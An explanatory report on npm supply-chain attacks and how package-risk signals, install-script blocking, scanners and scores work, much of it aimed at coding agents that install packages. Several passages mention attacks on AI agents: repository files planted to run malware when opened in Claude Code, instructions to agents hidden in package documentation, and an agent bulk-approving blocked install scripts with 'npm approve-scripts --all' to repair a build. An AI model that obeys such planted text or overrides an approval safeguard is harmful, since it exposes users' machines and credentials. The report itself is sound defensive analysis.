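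The build service's records showed that both workflow runs that published malware had failed, because the malware broke TanStack's tests. The normal publishing step never ran. According to SLSA, an alert for releases from failed runs could have revealed the attack within minutes, but the usual tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the run succeeded. Linsley thinks TanStack was lucky, since a more careful attacker would have left the tests working.

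GitHub has since made this route harder to exploit. According to its July overview, in June it stopped less trusted workflows from changing the cache that others use, and made a standard component refuse by default to fetch outsiders' code in the most commonly abused situations.

A different weakness let an attacker publish more than 30 Red Hat packages on 1 June. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) traces the releases to a legitimate maintainer's GitHub account, which the attacker had probably taken over by stealing credentials from a developer's computer. Red Hat required review for any code added to its main branch, so the attacker created temporary branches, each with a fake release workflow under the expected filename. The branches Boost Security recovered existed for 1 to 73 seconds.

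npm accepted the releases because its trusted publishing compares the workflow's filename and not the branch. A project can restrict publishing to certain branches through an optional GitHub setting, which Boost Security infers Red Hat had not used. The attestations recorded the temporary branches, with names such as `oidc-61fff775`, in a permanent public log. A check that compared the branch with earlier releases would have found the difference at once.

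Boost Security quotes the researcher Adnan Khan as saying that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". PATs are personal access tokens, which let programs use a GitHub account. Khan's view is a little unfair, because trusted publishing does remove one kind of credential that thieves look for. But an attacker who can add a workflow to the repository may not need that credential.

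Later that day, the same Red Hat account added files to existing branches. These files would run malware when someone opened the code in VS Code or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This part of the attack didn't use npm, so scoring packages couldn't have stopped it.

In August, all ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen also carried valid provenance, Socket reported. The malware then spread to other registries, as Endor Labs describes in *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another compromised package with a valid attestation in September. According to the software company Harness, some releases of a worm called ChainDrop also had valid attestations.

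### Trusting a name instead of a repository

The Red Hat and TanStack attackers ran code in the projects' own repositories. In October, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that could have let an attacker publish without running code there. It affected more than 1,500 npm packages, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026).

npm identified a trusted repository by its name, such as `owner/project`. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number, which it includes in the identity token, but npm ignored the number until the first successful release from that repository. Suppose a maintainer registered `anna/tool` as a trusted publisher but never published from it, then renamed the repository. An attacker could create a new `anna/tool`, add a workflow with the right filename and publish a malicious version of Anna's package.

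According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the flaw worked only if nobody had yet published from the repository, which kept it from affecting far more packages. The exposed packages were also fairly obscure, with a little over a million combined downloads a month. Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own packages. It is unknown whether anyone used it maliciously.

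Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted publisher now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes through it. The first successful release links the publisher to the repository's permanent identity. It is unclear whether GitHub also added this link to older configurations that projects had already used.

A malicious release made this way would carry a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. If earlier releases had no attestations, a rule that looks for lost ones would count the attack as an improvement. A package's first attestation is therefore also worth checking, especially if it names a repository the project has abandoned.

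Bloom argues that agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so many packages. The company, which sells protection for workplace computers, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, excluding dependencies. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom also stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the affected packages. That package was vulnerable to the attack, but there is no evidence that it was malicious.

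### Comparing a release with its own history

The attacks differ in what a check of the attestation would have found:

| Case | Attestation | Unusual detail |
|---|---|---|
| axios 1.14.1 | Missing | Earlier releases had one |
| Red Hat packages | Valid | A branch that had existed for seconds |
| TanStack packages | Valid | The workflow run had failed |
| Bloom's demonstration | Valid | A different repository had taken over the name |

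The easiest rule to automate is blocking a release that lacks an attestation when earlier releases had one. According to the developer guide from Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, the package manager pnpm can do this before installation with its `no-downgrade` setting, while npm's `npm audit signatures` command checks packages only after they are installed.

A stricter check would compare the repository, workflow and branch with those of the last few releases. It would have caught the Red Hat attack but not the TanStack one, where all three matched. It would also raise false alarms, because the first release from a new workflow may be normal. Since September, an npm package can have several trusted publishers, and GitHub expects projects to use them to separate stable versions from test versions.

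The author name on a commit is even less useful, because anyone can enter any name. The attacker in the TanStack case wrote the malicious commit under the name "claude", with an invented email address meant to look like it belonged to Anthropic's AI model.

### Downloads and stars

Popularity is useful for detecting lookalike names, because a program needs a list of well-known packages to detect that a new one's name differs from `requests` by a single letter. It also roughly indicates how much harm a hijacked release could do. But popularity is poor evidence that a particular release is safe, since the poisoned axios release belonged to one of the most popular packages on npm.

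Laurie Voss, then npm's chief technology officer, explained in *numeric precision matters* (2014) that npm's download count is the number of times it serves a package's file. The count includes downloads by build servers, mirrors and programs that analyse every package, so it doesn't measure how many people use the package. A publisher can also raise the count with a short script that downloads the package repeatedly.

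Counts of dependents, the packages that use a given package, can be manipulated too. The tea.xyz scheme offered cryptocurrency to open-source projects according to their importance, judged partly by how other packages depended on them. People responded by flooding npm with useless packages. *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* (Amazon Web Services, 2025) describes packages that existed mainly to collect these rewards. Most contained no code that attacked users, but they made dependency figures less reliable.

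GitHub stars, which users give to repositories they like, are for sale. In *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), He, Yang and colleagues looked for accounts that did almost nothing except give stars, and for groups of accounts that starred the same repositories at about the same time. They found that suspected fake stars surged in 2024 and mostly promoted short-lived repositories containing malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Their method can mistake unusual but honest behaviour for fraud.

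The publisher of a malicious package can make it look popular without buying stars by listing someone else's popular repository as its source, a trick called starjacking. Websites and tools that look up the stars for that repository then show them beside the malicious package. A score should count stars only if an attestation or other evidence confirms that the package came from that repository.

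### Detectors that use only metadata

Some researchers have tried to detect malicious packages from this metadata alone, without opening the files. The method is fast, and attackers can't evade it by hiding the harmful code. Its main weakness is that attackers write much of the metadata themselves.

*Malicious Package Detection using Metadata Information* (Halder, Bewong and colleagues, 2024) presents MeMPtec, a detector that divides its features into those that are easy to manipulate and those that are difficult. A feature counts as difficult if its value can move in only one direction or if the publisher has limited control over it. Package age is difficult to manipulate because it only increases with time, for example, whereas anyone can quickly lengthen a description. Compared with earlier detectors, MeMPtec reduced false positives by up to 97.56% and false negatives by up to 91.86%.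 These are the largest reductions from several comparisons, so the typical improvement was smaller. MeMPtec also held up better than earlier detectors when the researchers altered the metadata to deceive it.

Even the features that are hard to fake protect mainly against an attacker who starts with nothing. An attacker who takes over an established account inherits the package's age, long release history and real users, so a detector that relies on those features will probably rate the hijacked release as safe. Hijacked packages account for nearly all of the exposure.

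A detector could reduce this problem by treating new and established packages differently. For a package that appeared last week, age and the publisher's record are informative because there is little other evidence. For one that has existed for ten years, the detector should give those features almost no weight and look for changes since the last release, such as a different email address, publishing method or set of dependencies. In the TanStack attack, the publishing records looked normal, but the malicious versions listed a new optional dependency, which npm fetched from a commit on GitHub instead of from the registry. The detector would still miss a release with normal records whose only change is harmful code in the package's own files.

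## What do install scripts and the code itself tell?

Many legitimate packages need an install script, so one is most suspicious when it is new or has no obvious purpose. The rest of the code shows what a release can do but rarely proves the author's intent. Examining both can still expose malicious releases whose publishing records look normal.

### Why attackers use install scripts

Attackers like install scripts because these run with the user's permissions even if, as in the axios attack, no program ever loads the package.

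Blocking install scripts helps protect the many machines that install packages without ever running them, according to *Make install scripts opt-in*, a May 2026 proposal to change npm's defaults. A build server, for example, may only bundle code for a website. A common objection is that blocking scripts achieves little because the package's code will run later anyway, but that doesn't apply to these machines. Someone who mistypes a package name might also notice and delete the package before importing it, but an install script would already have run by then.

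In tests described in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), the harmful install code had usually run before a coding agent gave any warning.

npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability* warned years ago that an install script could publish copies of itself in the user's other packages. The Shai-Hulud worm did this in September 2025 and compromised more than 500 packages. A 2021 proposal to turn install scripts off by default had failed because it seemed too disruptive.

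### How many packages have one

The 2.2% figure for npm as a whole comes from Zahan and colleagues, who examined the latest version of almost 1.5 million packages in June 2021. They also examined popular packages and malicious ones npm had on record. Guo and colleagues later collected malicious releases, mostly from 2021 to 2025.

| Group | Number | Share with an install script |
|---|---|---|
| All npm packages, 2021 | 1,494,105 | 2.2% |
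| Popular packages, 2021 | 14,892 | 2.4% |
| Malicious packages on record at npm, 2021 | 3,635 | 93.9% |
| Malicious releases in Guo and colleagues' collection | 6,420 | 81.6% |

There seems to be no newer count for the whole registry. The May 2026 proposal lists as an open question how many popular packages still use scripts. The share has probably fallen, because many packages that used to compile code on the user's machine now come with precompiled files for each operating system.

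Install scripts are far more common in malware, but the table may exaggerate the difference. Researchers look for install scripts, so they are more likely to collect malware that uses them. Some attackers also publish the same harmful code under many names, and each copy counts separately. Even in 2021, more than 33,000 npm packages had install scripts, and most of them were presumably harmless. How much a script should raise a package's score therefore also depends on how rare malware is.

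A malicious release can have an install script without using it for the attack. Guo and colleagues found that 72.2% of the malicious releases used one for the attack. Most of these used a `preinstall` script, which runs even if the installation later fails. In 21.2% of all the malicious releases, the script contained the whole attack and the JavaScript files were harmless, so a scanner that reads only JavaScript files would miss it.

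Zahan and colleagues looked at 485 malicious packages with harmful commands written directly in `package.json`, nearly all of them in install scripts. In 344 packages the commands sent the user's data to a server, and in 115 they downloaded and ran another program. In the rest, they deleted files or let the attacker control the machine remotely.

A new install script in a package that never had one is more suspicious than a script that has been there for years. The May 2026 proposal considered blocking such new scripts automatically but dropped the idea, partly because it would miss a malicious update to a package that already had a script. A score can still use this signal, but for that reason it shouldn't rely on it alone.

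### What npm 12 changed

According to GitHub, npm 12 by default blocks unapproved install scripts, dependencies from Git or other web addresses, and the automatic compiling that some packages need. GitHub explains that even when users turned scripts off, a Git dependency could run code by including a settings file that replaced the `git` program npm uses. Blocking Git dependencies closes that gap. It would also have stopped npm from fetching the extra dependency in the TanStack attack, because that dependency came from a GitHub commit.

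At the end of an install, npm 12 lists the scripts it skipped. A user can then approve or deny each package, and npm records the decision. A denial covers every version, but an approval by default covers only the version installed, so the next release needs its own approval.

npm doesn't check that the name inside a package's files matches the name on the registry, so a malicious package could call itself by a trusted name. The proposal therefore requires npm to match approvals against the lockfile's record of where the package came from. A program that looks up a package score should do the same.

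The new defaults cover only dependencies, so npm still runs the project's own install scripts. An agent that downloads a stranger's project and runs `npm install` in its folder can therefore run that stranger's code. Blocking scripts also gives little protection against a tool started with `npx`, because that command runs the tool's main code right after downloading it.

### A script becomes a request for approval

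Before npm 12, npm ran install scripts automatically. Now someone has to decide whether each script may run, and a score could help with that decision. Gooding (2026) points out in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that npm's list of pending approvals shows the command each script runs, but not which files it reads or whether it contacts a server.

Some packages don't work without their install scripts. One is bcrypt, a library for protecting passwords with about 5 million weekly downloads. If npm skips bcrypt's script, the install still succeeds, but the program may fail later when it tries to load a part that npm never compiled. The `strict-allow-scripts` setting makes the install fail immediately instead, which is better for agents because the error points to the missing approval.

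Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* warns that developers may tire of requests to approve install scripts and approve everything. The command `npm approve-scripts --all` approves the scripts of every package except those the user has already denied. An agent trying to repair a failed build could easily run that command.

OpenSourceMalware's *The Pros and Cons of NPM v12's Security Improvements* (2026) compares the change with one in the code editor VS Code. In January 2026, VS Code stopped running a project's automatic tasks by default, but attackers still use them because many developers have turned the feature back on.

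These are reasons to keep an agent from approving scripts by itself, but npm's new default is still a large improvement. Most packages have no install script, so most installs need no approval. When a new script appears, the agent can leave it disabled and check whether the program works without it. If the program fails, a person or a stricter automated check can decide whether to allow the script.

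### Code that runs on import

NodeSource's *npm v12 Blocks Install Scripts. So Why Aren't You Safe Yet?* describes npm 12's blocking of install scripts as removing "the trigger, not the capability itself". Harmful code in a package's ordinary files can still run, because importing a JavaScript package immediately runs any code outside a function.

Guo and colleagues' data suggest that many attackers would have to change very little if install scripts were blocked. In 46.9% of the malicious releases, harmful code was in `index.js`, the file that JavaScript normally loads when a program imports a package. If an install script used to start that file, blocking the script only delays the attack until the package is imported.

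The axios attacker would have had to change axios's own code to get past npm 12, and a reviewer would have been more likely to notice that change.

Some attackers have also made npm run code during installation without declaring a script. A check that looks only for declared scripts would miss this. Gooding reports that npm 12 blocks one such method, which attackers had used in several waves.

All the malicious releases that Guo and colleagues studied predate npm 12, so the 81.6% comes from a time when attackers could count on install scripts running. That share will probably fall, and the absence of a script will then be even weaker evidence that a release is safe.

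OpenSourceMalware expects harmless packages to become harder to recognise too. Authors who can no longer rely on install scripts may download the files they need indirectly, which looks like an attempt to avoid detection. This is plausible, but it would be simpler for honest authors to publish the compiled files for each operating system as separate packages, as the build tool esbuild does.

### Other languages

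What a script tells depends on the package manager. *install script allowlists* (2026) compares the rules in dozens of them, including these:

| Package manager | Code that can run before anyone uses the package | Default |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm 11 (JavaScript) | Install scripts | Blocked, and the install fails if any are unreviewed |
| Bun (JavaScript) | Install scripts | Blocked, except for a built-in list of trusted packages |
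| Composer (PHP) | Plugins | Blocked until approved |
| pip (Python) | Build code, if pip installs from source | Runs |
| Cargo (Rust) | Build scripts and code that runs inside the compiler | Runs when the project is compiled |
| Go's own tool | None in an ordinary download or build | Nothing to block |

Python packages usually come as wheels, ready-made files that have no install scripts. If pip chooses the source version, it may have to run the package's build code. The option `--only-binary :all:` prevents this by refusing source versions, but then some packages won't install.

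Rust users can't turn off a dependency's build script, so an agent has to check the package before compiling the project. Scoring every Rust build script like a new npm install script would raise many false alarms, but checking only for npm's script names would miss the Rust scripts.

### The same functions for different purposes

Code that could do harm is fairly easy to find, but it is difficult to tell whether a package is malicious, because harmless packages contain much of the same code. Guo and colleagues call this the gap between capability (what a function makes possible) and intent (what the author uses it for).

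Suppose one package is a build tool and another is a credential thief. Both call the same three JavaScript functions:

| Function | Build tool | Credential thief |
|---|---|---|
| `fs.readFile` | Reads the project's settings | Reads the user's npm token |
| `https.request` | Downloads a compiler | Sends the token to the attacker |
| `child_process.exec` | Starts the compiler | Deletes the evidence |

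Because both packages use these three functions, a scanner can't separate the malicious package from the harmless one by flagging the functions, and it would miss the malicious one if it ignored them. It has to find out which file each package reads, where the contents go and whether that fits the package's purpose.

Even this may not be enough, because a legitimate login library also reads a secret and sends it to a server to log in. The only visible difference from a malicious package may be the server's address, and the scanner may be unable to identify its owner.

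### How scanners examine code

Pattern rules are the simplest method. The scanner searches the files for certain functions, words or addresses. This is fast, and the warnings are easy to explain. But a rule may match text that never runs. Guo and colleagues found that OSSGadget, a free set of tools from Microsoft, raised many false alarms because it matched the names of download programs in comments and instructions.

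Zahan and colleagues searched the 33,249 packages with install scripts for keywords such as download commands and the names of sensitive system files. The search flagged 74 packages, of which only 11 were malicious. A person could check 74 packages, but blocking them all automatically would have blocked 63 harmless ones.

Attackers can disguise the words that a rule looks for, but heavy disguise is unusual. Guo and colleagues found that more tools caught releases that used four or more hiding techniques than releases that used two or three.

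A more careful method, called taint analysis, traces data through the program. The scanner marks a secret, such as the contents of a token file, and follows it from one variable to the next. If the secret reaches a network call, the scanner raises an alarm. In the example, it would flag the malicious package but not the build tool, whose settings never leave the computer.

What a scanner flags depends on how much evidence it requires. GENIE, a research tool, has a rule that flags theft of system information only if at least three different pieces of data reach the same web request. This avoids many false alarms but misses a package that steals only one piece. GuardDog, a free scanner from Datadog, traces data from sensitive sources to the network and keeps a list of install scripts known to be harmless.

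Tracing fails when an attacker puts the whole theft into one system command, because the secret never passes through the JavaScript code that the scanner follows. Such attacks have become more common. Between 2021 and 2023, the average number of calls to sensitive functions in a malicious package fell from 12.5 to 6.8. In 2024 and 2025, about one in eight malicious packages made only one or two such calls, and half of those only ran a single system command.

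A sandbox avoids this problem by running the package and recording which files it opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. Disguised code still has to open the token file to steal it. A sandbox would have had a good chance of catching the axios malware, which contacted its server almost at once.

Malware can evade a sandbox test by waiting until the test is over, checking whether it is running on a test machine, or acting only when a program calls a certain function. Since npm 12, a sandbox that only installs a package with the default settings will also miss most install scripts. The tester should allow the scripts, then import the package and try its main functions.

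Comparing a release with the previous one leaves less code to examine. In the axios attack, this comparison would have exposed both the new dependency in axios and the install script that the attacker added to plain-crypto-js after its clean first version.

Comparing a release with the previous one is impossible when a package is new, as when an attacker registers a hallucinated name. The comparison also helps less after a major rewrite, when thousands of lines change at once. If a malicious release goes unnoticed, it becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so the harmful code no longer appears as a change. A scanner should therefore also examine the whole package from time to time.

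A language model can read the code and judge whether it fits the package's purpose, which is hard to do with fixed rules. For example, it might accept a build tool that downloads a compiler but flag a date-formatting library that reads the user's npm token.

The way a scanner prompts the model greatly affects how much malware it catches. Guo and colleagues tested two designs with the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI prompts the model to judge the code in three rounds and challenge its own conclusions, which often made it withdraw a correct warning. IntelGuard first finds similar cases in a collection built from more than 8,000 reports on earlier attacks, then prompts the model to compare the code with them. IntelGuard caught about twice as much of the malware as SocketAI.

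SocketAI also read at most 20 files per package, so it missed harmful code in the files it didn't read. For updates, showing a model only the changes, as Desimone's tool did, would reduce this problem.

All these methods can miss code that the package downloads later, as the MALFEX packages did. JamieMagee (2026), who proposed blocking install scripts, conceded in the discussion *[RFC] Make install scripts opt-in* that approving an exact version doesn't solve this either. Proposed remedies include limiting network access during installation and accepting a download only if its checksum matches one recorded in advance. Without such safeguards, a scanner should treat a script that downloads and runs an unverified program as a risk, even if the program is harmless at the time of the scan.

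## How are the signals combined into one score?

Most package scoring systems combine signals with fixed rules, a weighted sum or a trained classifier, and some use lightweight checks to decide which packages get a more resource-intensive one. Many have the weakness that a package's good reputation can cancel out evidence against a particular release.

### What one signal is worth

How much a signal should raise a score depends partly on the base rate, the share of all releases that are malicious. Assume that one release in 1,000 is. In the figures from Guo and colleagues and from the 2021 count of npm, 81.6% of malicious releases and 2.2% of all packages declared an install script. Since nearly all packages are harmless, 2.2% is also a fair estimate for the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 releases, that gives:

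| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With an install script | 82 | 2,198 |
| Without one | 18 | 97,702 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

A release with an install script therefore has about a 3.6% chance of being malicious (82 out of 2,280), up from 0.1%.

The same calculation is quicker in odds, the ratio of malicious to harmless releases. The odds start at 1 to 999. Install scripts are about 37 times as common in malicious releases (81.6% divided by 2.2%), so finding one multiplies the odds by 37, to roughly 1 to 27. Even with a signal this strong, about 27 harmless releases have an install script for every malicious one that does. The absence of a script lowers the probability that a release is malicious to about 0.02%, based on figures that predate npm 12.

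The probability that a release is malicious depends as much on the base rate as on the signal. Finding a script would raise that probability to 27% if one release in 100 were malicious, but only to 0.4% if one in 10,000 were. An agent that mostly installs famous libraries probably faces a lower base rate than a scanner that checks every upload, so the agent should assign a lower probability to a release with the same script.

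### Signals that go together

Multiplying the odds again for each further signal works only if the signals are independent within each group. Among harmless releases, for example, having one signal must not make another more likely. Newness and low downloads are far from independent, because a package that appeared yesterday has had no time to collect downloads.

Suppose that newness and low downloads each multiply the odds by 10 when taken alone. The figure is invented for illustration.

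| Signals counted | Odds multiplied by | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| Install script | 37 | 3.6% |
| Script and new package | 370 | 27% |
| Script, new package and low downloads, as if independent | 3,700 | 79% |
| The same three, allowing for the overlap | 410 | 29% |

The last row assumes that low downloads are only 1.1 times as common among new malicious packages as among new harmless ones, since almost every new package has few. A system that blocks anything above 50% would block this package because it had counted newness twice. It would do the same to any honest author whose first release needs an install script. (Even 29% may be too high, since scripts and newness could overlap too.)

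Commercial scores can count the same fact more than once. Arnica's *3rd party package reputation* lists the days since a package first appeared, its stars, the number of packages that depend on it and its OpenSSF Scorecard rating as separate factors. A package published yesterday will do badly on most of them because it is new.

Signals can overlap heavily. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of 0.84 between two Scorecard checks that both read a project's workflow files. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two checks always ranked projects in the same order. A simple remedy is to group related signals and count only the strongest in each group.

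### Fixed rules and weighted sums

A fixed rule assigns a particular verdict to a particular finding, so people can predict the result and explain it afterwards. The checker pkgxray works this way. Among other things, it compares the files on npm with the tagged source code on GitHub and looks for instructions to AI agents in the documentation. No language model helps decide the verdict, so those instructions can't manipulate it. But fixed rules handle weak evidence poorly, because three mildly odd facts may deserve attention even if none of them breaks a rule.

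A weighted sum can combine several weak pieces of evidence, but it also lets good marks make up for bad ones. The formula in Socket's *Package Scores* guards against good marks hiding bad ones. It converts each measurement to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. In the supply chain risk category, the download count has a weight of 5, more than any other single measurement. Alerts have weights of 1 to 3, depending on their severity.

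Under the published weights, a package with no dependencies and no alerts averages 70 if it has no downloads and almost 100 if it has 50,000. A critical alert would lower the more popular package's average only to 94, so Socket caps the result at 25 for any package with a critical alert, regardless of downloads. A final step adjusts the score for the project's size and popularity, using constants that the formula doesn't specify. Socket warns that its current system may differ from the published one.

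SourceRank, a score from the package index Libraries.io, adds up 18 measures without such a cap. For instance, a package gains points for having a README file or for reaching version 1.0.0. *SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a low SourceRank identifies malware, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged packages that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious packages that are flagged).

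SourceRank reached an F1 of 94.5% on an older research collection. Its best F1 was 14.87% on 48,666 packages uploaded to PyPI in late 2024, of which 210 were malicious.

The main reason is that SourceRank subtracts five points once a registry has removed a package. Every malicious package in the older collection had lost those points, so the score mostly reflected that somebody else had already found the malware. Five months after the collection of recent packages ended, Libraries.io had recorded the removal of only six of the 210 malicious ones. When the team corrected the remaining records by hand, the F1 rose to 80%, but by then nobody could install those packages from PyPI.

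SourceRank is also easy to inflate. Libraries.io doesn't verify that a package belongs to the repository it names, so linking to another project's repository improves five of the 18 measures. This is a form of starjacking that affects more than the star count. Montaruli and colleagues found 15 recent malicious packages that used it. These packages had an average SourceRank of 10, compared with 7.75 for harmless packages.

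### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples how much each signal should count. Many classifiers can also learn that low downloads mean little in a new package, which a plain sum can't express. But a classifier can only learn from attacks that people have already found, and it would have relied heavily on the removal penalty in SourceRank.

A classifier's output depends on how common malware was in its training data, so it may not be the real probability that a package is malicious. Researchers often train classifiers on collections in which about half the packages are malicious. If such a classifier gives a release a score of 90%, that means odds of 9 to 1 when malware is as common as harmless code. If only one release in 1,000 is malicious, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. An agent that received only the 90% figure would greatly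 overestimate the risk.

The classifier also needs a cut-off score above which it raises an alarm, and the right cut-off depends on who has to deal with the alarms. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a classifier for Python packages that its developers tuned for two groups of users. For PyPI's administrators, whose workload is harder to manage because it covers a whole registry, the developers aimed to flag 0.1% of harmless packages. For a multinational company that wanted to monitor the 1,596 packages it used, they allowed 10%, which still left the company only 1.24 false alarms a day to look at.

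### Cheap checks first

A language model is slow if it has to read every file of every package. A tiered scanner runs quick checks on everything and sends only the doubtful packages to the model. The slowest tool in Guo and colleagues' tests would need about 51 copies running in parallel to keep up with npm, but only three if quick checks cleared 19 out of 20 packages.

Malware that the quick checks miss never reaches the slow check, so the scanner misses it. If the quick checks catch 90% of malware and the slow check catches 90% of what it receives, the whole scanner catches 81%.

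Superagent's *Packages* documents a three-tier scheme made for AI agents. The agent, or a program acting for it, submits a package's registry, name and exact version, such as `npm:lodash@4.17.21`. Superagent then produces three scores:

1. Identity covers the package's age, weekly downloads and maintainers, along with signs of quality and maintenance.
2. Behaviour covers install scripts, network access and other alerts about the package.
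3. Content comes from a language model's assessment of the risk, which Superagent inverts into a safety score from 0 to 100, so a high number is good.

Superagent may also give a verdict of "suspicious" or "dangerous" and name the threat, such as access to credentials. The documentation contains no formula for turning the three scores into the verdict. It also doesn't specify whether every package goes through all three tiers or whether a good identity score is enough to skip the language model. A good identity score shouldn't be enough, because a hijacked package can still have a very good one.

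Keeping the three scores separate is a good idea because an average would hide informative combinations, such as when a famous library with a high identity score suddenly gets a very low content score.

If a scan fails, Superagent reports the package as `package_unscannable` rather than safe. Otherwise, an attacker might be able to get a malicious package reported as safe by making the scan fail, for example by publishing something too large or too strangely built for the scanner to open.

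A scan of axios 1.14.1 alone would have missed the harmful code in its dependency plain-crypto-js. A check before installation has to score the exact version of every package that the package manager is about to fetch, and act on the lowest score. An average could hide a dangerous package, because 49 packages that score 95 and one that scores 0 still average about 93.

### Discounts for a good reputation

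In July 2026 a new version of @ai-support-agent/cli appeared on npm. PkgRadar's *npm:@ai-support-agent/cli@0.3.2-beta.1* gives the results of a commercial scanner that examines packages without running them. The scanner assigned 12 points because the program turned off the check that it is talking to the right server. Three findings about access to files that hold credentials added 10, 5 and 5 points, for a total of 32.

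PkgRadar then lowers a score when a package's public reputation makes new malware seem unlikely. Here it lists a 30% discount because the package was "established", with 376 published versions, and a 70% discount because GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated workflows, had published it. PkgRadar doesn't explain there how the two combine, and the possibilities differ quite a lot:

| Method | Calculation | Remaining points |
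|---|---|---|
| Add the discounts | 32 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.7) | 0 |
| Apply one after the other | 32 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Apply only the larger | 32 × 0.3 | 9.6 |

The badge beside the verdict seems to show a score of 9, which would fit the last method with the decimals cut off. If PkgRadar added the discounts, no amount of evidence in the code could produce a score above zero.

The verdict was nevertheless "high risk", because the release matched an outside malware report, which fixes the verdict at high regardless of other signals. That report, OSV's *MAL-2026-10707* (2026), came from Amazon's scanner and appeared about 18 hours after the release. An agent that checked the release during those 18 hours would have received a score with at least 70% of the points taken off. Whether PkgRadar would still have advised blocking the release depends on its threshold. The report at first covered only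 this version, and the previous one, 0.3.2-beta.0, was added three weeks later.

Whether the package was malicious is open to some dispute. The program let its vendor's server run commands, change files and restart the machine, and it launched whenever the computer started. The report acknowledges that remote control was the product's documented purpose, but calls the program a back door "regardless of framing". The outside confirmation that settled PkgRadar's verdict was therefore partly a judgement about the gap between what a program can do and what it is meant to do.

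Neither discount had a strong basis. The package had existed only since February, a publisher can release as many versions as they like, and anyone can publish through GitHub Actions. The malicious TanStack releases came from that project's real GitHub workflow, so a discount for trusted automation would presumably have applied to them too. Reputation can reasonably reduce the points for vague signs, such as a long gap between releases, but it shouldn't reduce the points for what a scanner finds in the code.

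### Malicious now, or exposed to a takeover?

Socket's formula and SourceRank treat popularity as a sign of safety. Commit, a service that scores packages from public registry and GitHub data, treats it as a sign of both safety and risk. It gives up to 25 points for age, 25 for downloads, 20 for regular releases, 15 for the number of maintainers and 15 for the state of the GitHub repository. In April 2026, just after the attack, axios scored 89 out of 100, losing all 11 points for having a single maintainer on npm.

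Commit nevertheless marked axios as CRITICAL, a flag it applies to any package with one maintainer and more than 10 million weekly downloads, regardless of its total score. By Commit's count, 16 of the 41 npm packages with that many downloads had only one maintainer. High downloads also raise the total score, because Commit's published scoring code gives 22 points for more than a million weekly downloads and three more if they are growing.

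This is less contradictory than it looks, because the flag and a malware score estimate different things.

| | Chance of malice now | Exposure to a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | One release | The whole package |
| From axios 1.14.0 to 1.14.1 | Should rise sharply | Stays the same |
| Effect of high popularity | Weak reassurance | More victims, and a better target |
| Sensible use | Deciding whether to install this release | Deciding how closely to check new releases |

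An exposure flag is a poor reason to refuse an installation. Commit's *Your AI Coding Assistant Is Now a Supply Chain Attack Surface* shows its tool stopping an agent from installing axios, which scored 86, and advising the agent to find a safer alternative or ask the user. The tool would stop every release of axios, good or bad, as long as the project has one publisher. An agent looking for an alternative might well settle on an obscure library that nobody watches. A longer cooldown for flagged packages would make better use of the same information.

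Commit argues that its flag would have picked out earlier victims before they were attacked. According to Commit, LiteLLM fits the rule. But Commit's main historical example, ua-parser-js, had about 8 million weekly downloads when attackers hijacked it in 2021, which is below the threshold. Examples chosen after the attacks are also weak evidence that the flag can predict them. A fair test would flag packages today and compare how often they are hijacked over the next few years with how often equally popular packages with several maintainers are.

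Commit acknowledges most of the limits. It says the flag identifies "exposure, not certainty" and expects most flagged packages never to be attacked. It doesn't inspect code, and it records only the current number of maintainers, so a package that has just gone from five maintainers to one looks the same as a package that has always had a single maintainer.

### OpenSSF Scorecard

Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, rates how a project's developers work. It checks, among other things, whether someone reviews code before it is merged, whether automated workflows have more permissions than they need, and whether the code has known vulnerabilities. Each check gives a mark from 0 to 10. The total is an average of these marks, weighted by risk level. Critical checks have a weight of 10, high-risk ones 7.5, medium-risk ones 5 and low-risk ones 2.5.

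Suppose a project has only three checks, scoring 10 for avoiding dangerous workflows (critical), 0 for code review (high) and 10 for having a licence (low). Its total would be (100 + 0 + 25) ÷ 20, or 6.25. Scorecard leaves a check out of the average if it can't find enough evidence for it. This is fair to the project, but Superagent takes the opposite, more cautious approach to failed scans.

Another project could score 6.25 with excellent code review and a dangerous workflow. OpenSSF warns that users can't tell from a total what a project does or doesn't do, and suggests that they test for the specific facts they care about, such as whether the owner has archived the repository.

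For an agent about to install a package, the larger problem is that Scorecard rates the source repository and never examines the release. It uses a package name only to find the repository on GitHub. The axios attacker uploaded the poisoned releases directly to npm, so they would not have changed the repository's rating. OpenSSF's public scan of a million projects also runs only once a week, and the attack lasted three hours.

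Most packages score too low for a strict threshold to be practical. In an analysis cited by *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026), 75.9% of PyPI packages scored 0 on *Maintained*, a check that a project is active and at least 90 days old. Many of those are probably small libraries that work and need no changes. About 90% of the npm repositories in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) had a total score of 3.6 or less out of 10, so an agent that required a 5 would reject nearly all of them.

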